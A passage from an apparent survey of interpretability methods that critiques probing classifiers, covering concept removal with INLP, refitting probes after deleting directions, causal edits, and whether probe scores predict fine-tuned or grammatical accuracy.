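Removing random directions for comparison controls for how much information is removed, but not for whether it is the wrong information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) makes this objection. If a property correlates with the task label, a probe for the property will tend to put weight on task features too, so removing the probe's direction damages those features.

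Take the classifier that uses only m, the sentiment, and ignores t. Suppose that most positive reviews in the probe's training data are in the past tense, so the tense probe learns w = (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). A strongly past-tense positive review might have the vector (1, 3). Removing the probe's direction gives

(1, 3) − (7/5)(1, 2) = (−0.4, 0.2).

The first number is now negative, so the classifier labels the review negative. Its accuracy falls, and amnesic probing would count this drop as evidence that the classifier used tense.

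Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe can use sentiment even when tense alone already gives it 100% accuracy. Max-margin training finds the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. If sentiment helps to separate just those few examples, giving it some weight widens the margin.

To test this, they trained each classifier on data in which the property never varied, much as Ravichander and colleagues had done, to ensure that it did not use the property. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP. On MultiNLI, the task was to detect contradictions, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation between negation and contradiction. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the property was correlated with the task label. On a synthetic task, accuracy fell to chance even without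 a correlation, because enough rounds of projection can remove everything. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because after only some of the rounds the synthetic-task classifier could depend on the irrelevant property more than it had at the start.

The objection is serious for part of speech, because a word's identity, which BERT has to predict, largely determines its part of speech. Elazar and colleagues' second control partly addresses this. After they supplied the true coarse part of speech, word accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the removal had irretrievably destroyed little else. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

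Kumar and colleagues recommend checking any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property. In the film-review example, the researcher could fine-tune a second classifier on past-tense reviews only and remove tense from both. If both get worse by the same amount, the researcher can't tell from the drop whether the first one uses tense. The probe's training sentences should also have the same mix of positive and negative reviews in each tense, which removes the correlation between tense and sentiment that biases the probe.

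Researchers can also change the property instead of deleting it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT's choice of verb form after subjects like "the boy with the keys". An edit changes the vector to encode a plural subject, and the researcher checks whether BERT then prefers "lock" to "locks". Separate probes measured how completely the subject's number had changed and how far the other noun's number had stayed the same. No method did well on both measures at every layer, but edits were far more reliable than removal. Canby and colleagues therefore see Kumar and colleagues' objection as a problem mainly for removal methods.

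### One direction is not the whole property

Many studies skip INLP's repeated rounds. They delete only the direction the probe found, then treat a large loss of task accuracy as proof that the model needs the property and a small loss as proof that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether this deletion removes the property by training a new probe on the changed vectors. The new probe matched the original probe's accuracy in every case checked.

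The networks were small and had to track a running state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply its brackets are nested. In a transformer trained on brackets, deleting one direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe still recovered the nesting depth perfectly. In a Mamba network (a different architecture) trained on parity, the new probe scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% for the old one.

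In Jiang's explanation, the vector stores the property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). A model whose later layers depend on the first copy then fails even though y is still present, while a model that depends on the second copy is unaffected even though it may need y for every answer. The size of the drop in performance therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the property. A large drop can still show that the model uses the deleted direction, provided that deleting comparable random directions does little harm.

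Refitting the probe shows that the removal failed, but to fix the test, the researcher has to keep removing directions until a new probe falls to chance. Jiang did this with up to 100 of the 128 directions in each layer and found that properties that had seemed unused mattered a great deal. On parity and a task about reordering objects, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy. Deleting the larger set removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

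Two results qualify this. In one Mamba network, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network's own accuracy did not fall. The network therefore did not need parity in linear form at that layer. In an LSTM, an older kind of network, removal eliminated 97% of the network's above-chance accuracy on parity, but a new probe still scored 85.9%. By Jiang's own standard, this loss does not show that the network needed parity, because much of that information was still available. Removal was also incomplete in most of the larger pre-trained models. A property that no linear probe can find may survive in non-linear form.

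A probe's direction can also combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness on the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a vector into many learned features, to compare the features important for the probe with those important for the model. Removing features important for both changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features important only for the probe changed it in 6% of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1%.

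### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

Probe scores might predict how well a model performs, even if they don't show how it works. Conneau and colleagues' correlations between SentEval probing and downstream tasks suggested this for some properties. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tested the idea on five pre-trained transformers, including RoBERTa and ALBERT. They also made 20 damaged copies by training four of the models on scrambled text for different lengths of time. They probed the first token's representation in all 25 models with seven SentEval tasks at each of 12 layers, which gave 84 scores per model. They then fine-tuned every model on six tasks, such as classifying film reviews and detecting paraphrases.

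Zhu and colleagues then used linear regression to predict a model's fine-tuned accuracy from its probe scores before fine-tuning. They measured the error on models left out of the fit and compared it with the error of a regression on random numbers. With the best three of the 84 probe scores, the error was 42% to 81% smaller, depending on the fine-tuning task.

The way Zhu and colleagues chose those three scores makes the result look better than it is. There are 95,284 ways to pick three scores from 84, and with only 25 models, some combinations will fit well by luck. When they repeated the analysis with 400 probing examples per class instead of 1,200, only two of the 18 chosen scores stayed the same, though the error reductions were similar. This suggests that many combinations predict about equally well, and that no particular property is responsible.

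They avoided this selection when they used all 12 layers of a single probing task, which reduced the error by about 40% on average. But the baseline, a regression on 12 random numbers, is too easy to beat. Fitted to 20 models at a time, it mostly fits noise, and its expected error is about 1.7 times that of always predicting the average accuracy. A 40% reduction therefore only brings the error down to about what always predicting the average would give. With three random numbers the factor is only 1.1, so the three-score results do not have this problem.

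Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about syntax in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 undamaged models with up to 8 billion parameters and scored how much of each sentence's parse tree the probes recovered. They compared these scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

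None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. The structural probe, the same kind that Pérez-Mayos and colleagues used, had a p-value of 0.117 and an adjusted R² of 0.049. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to showed a significant relation. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because a control probe trained on word similarity, which has nothing to do with syntax, also predicted one of the grammatical tests.

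They also compared the probe with the model sentence by sentence. A model presumably has to link a verb to its subject to choose the right verb form, so for each pair they checked whether the probe recovered that link in the grammatical sentence and whether the model chose correctly. On three of the four hard sets of pairs they examined, one succeeded and the other failed in 40% to 60% of cases for most models, which is close to the 50% expected from unrelated coin tosses.

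The overall null result doesn't rule out a moderate relation. An adjusted R² of 0.049 with 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. Comparing individual sentences gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the small number of models.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and colleagues chose among many probe scores for several properties to predict accuracy after fine-tuning, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used one syntax score from one layer to predict grammatical preferences without fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues also had an advantage because their set included models trained on scrambled text. Such training makes a model worse at most things, so probe scores and fine-tuned accuracy can fall together, and almost any probe score can then show how badly a model is damaged. The 32 models that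 Agarwal and colleagues compared were intact, so they lacked this shared cause.

Neither study changes a model's vectors, so neither tests whether the model uses the property that a probe detects. Probe scores could predict task accuracy perfectly even if no model used the property, because better pre-training could improve both. A fairer test of prediction would choose three SentEval scores in advance, measure them on undamaged models, and use them to predict the fine-tuned accuracy of model families that were not included in the fit.
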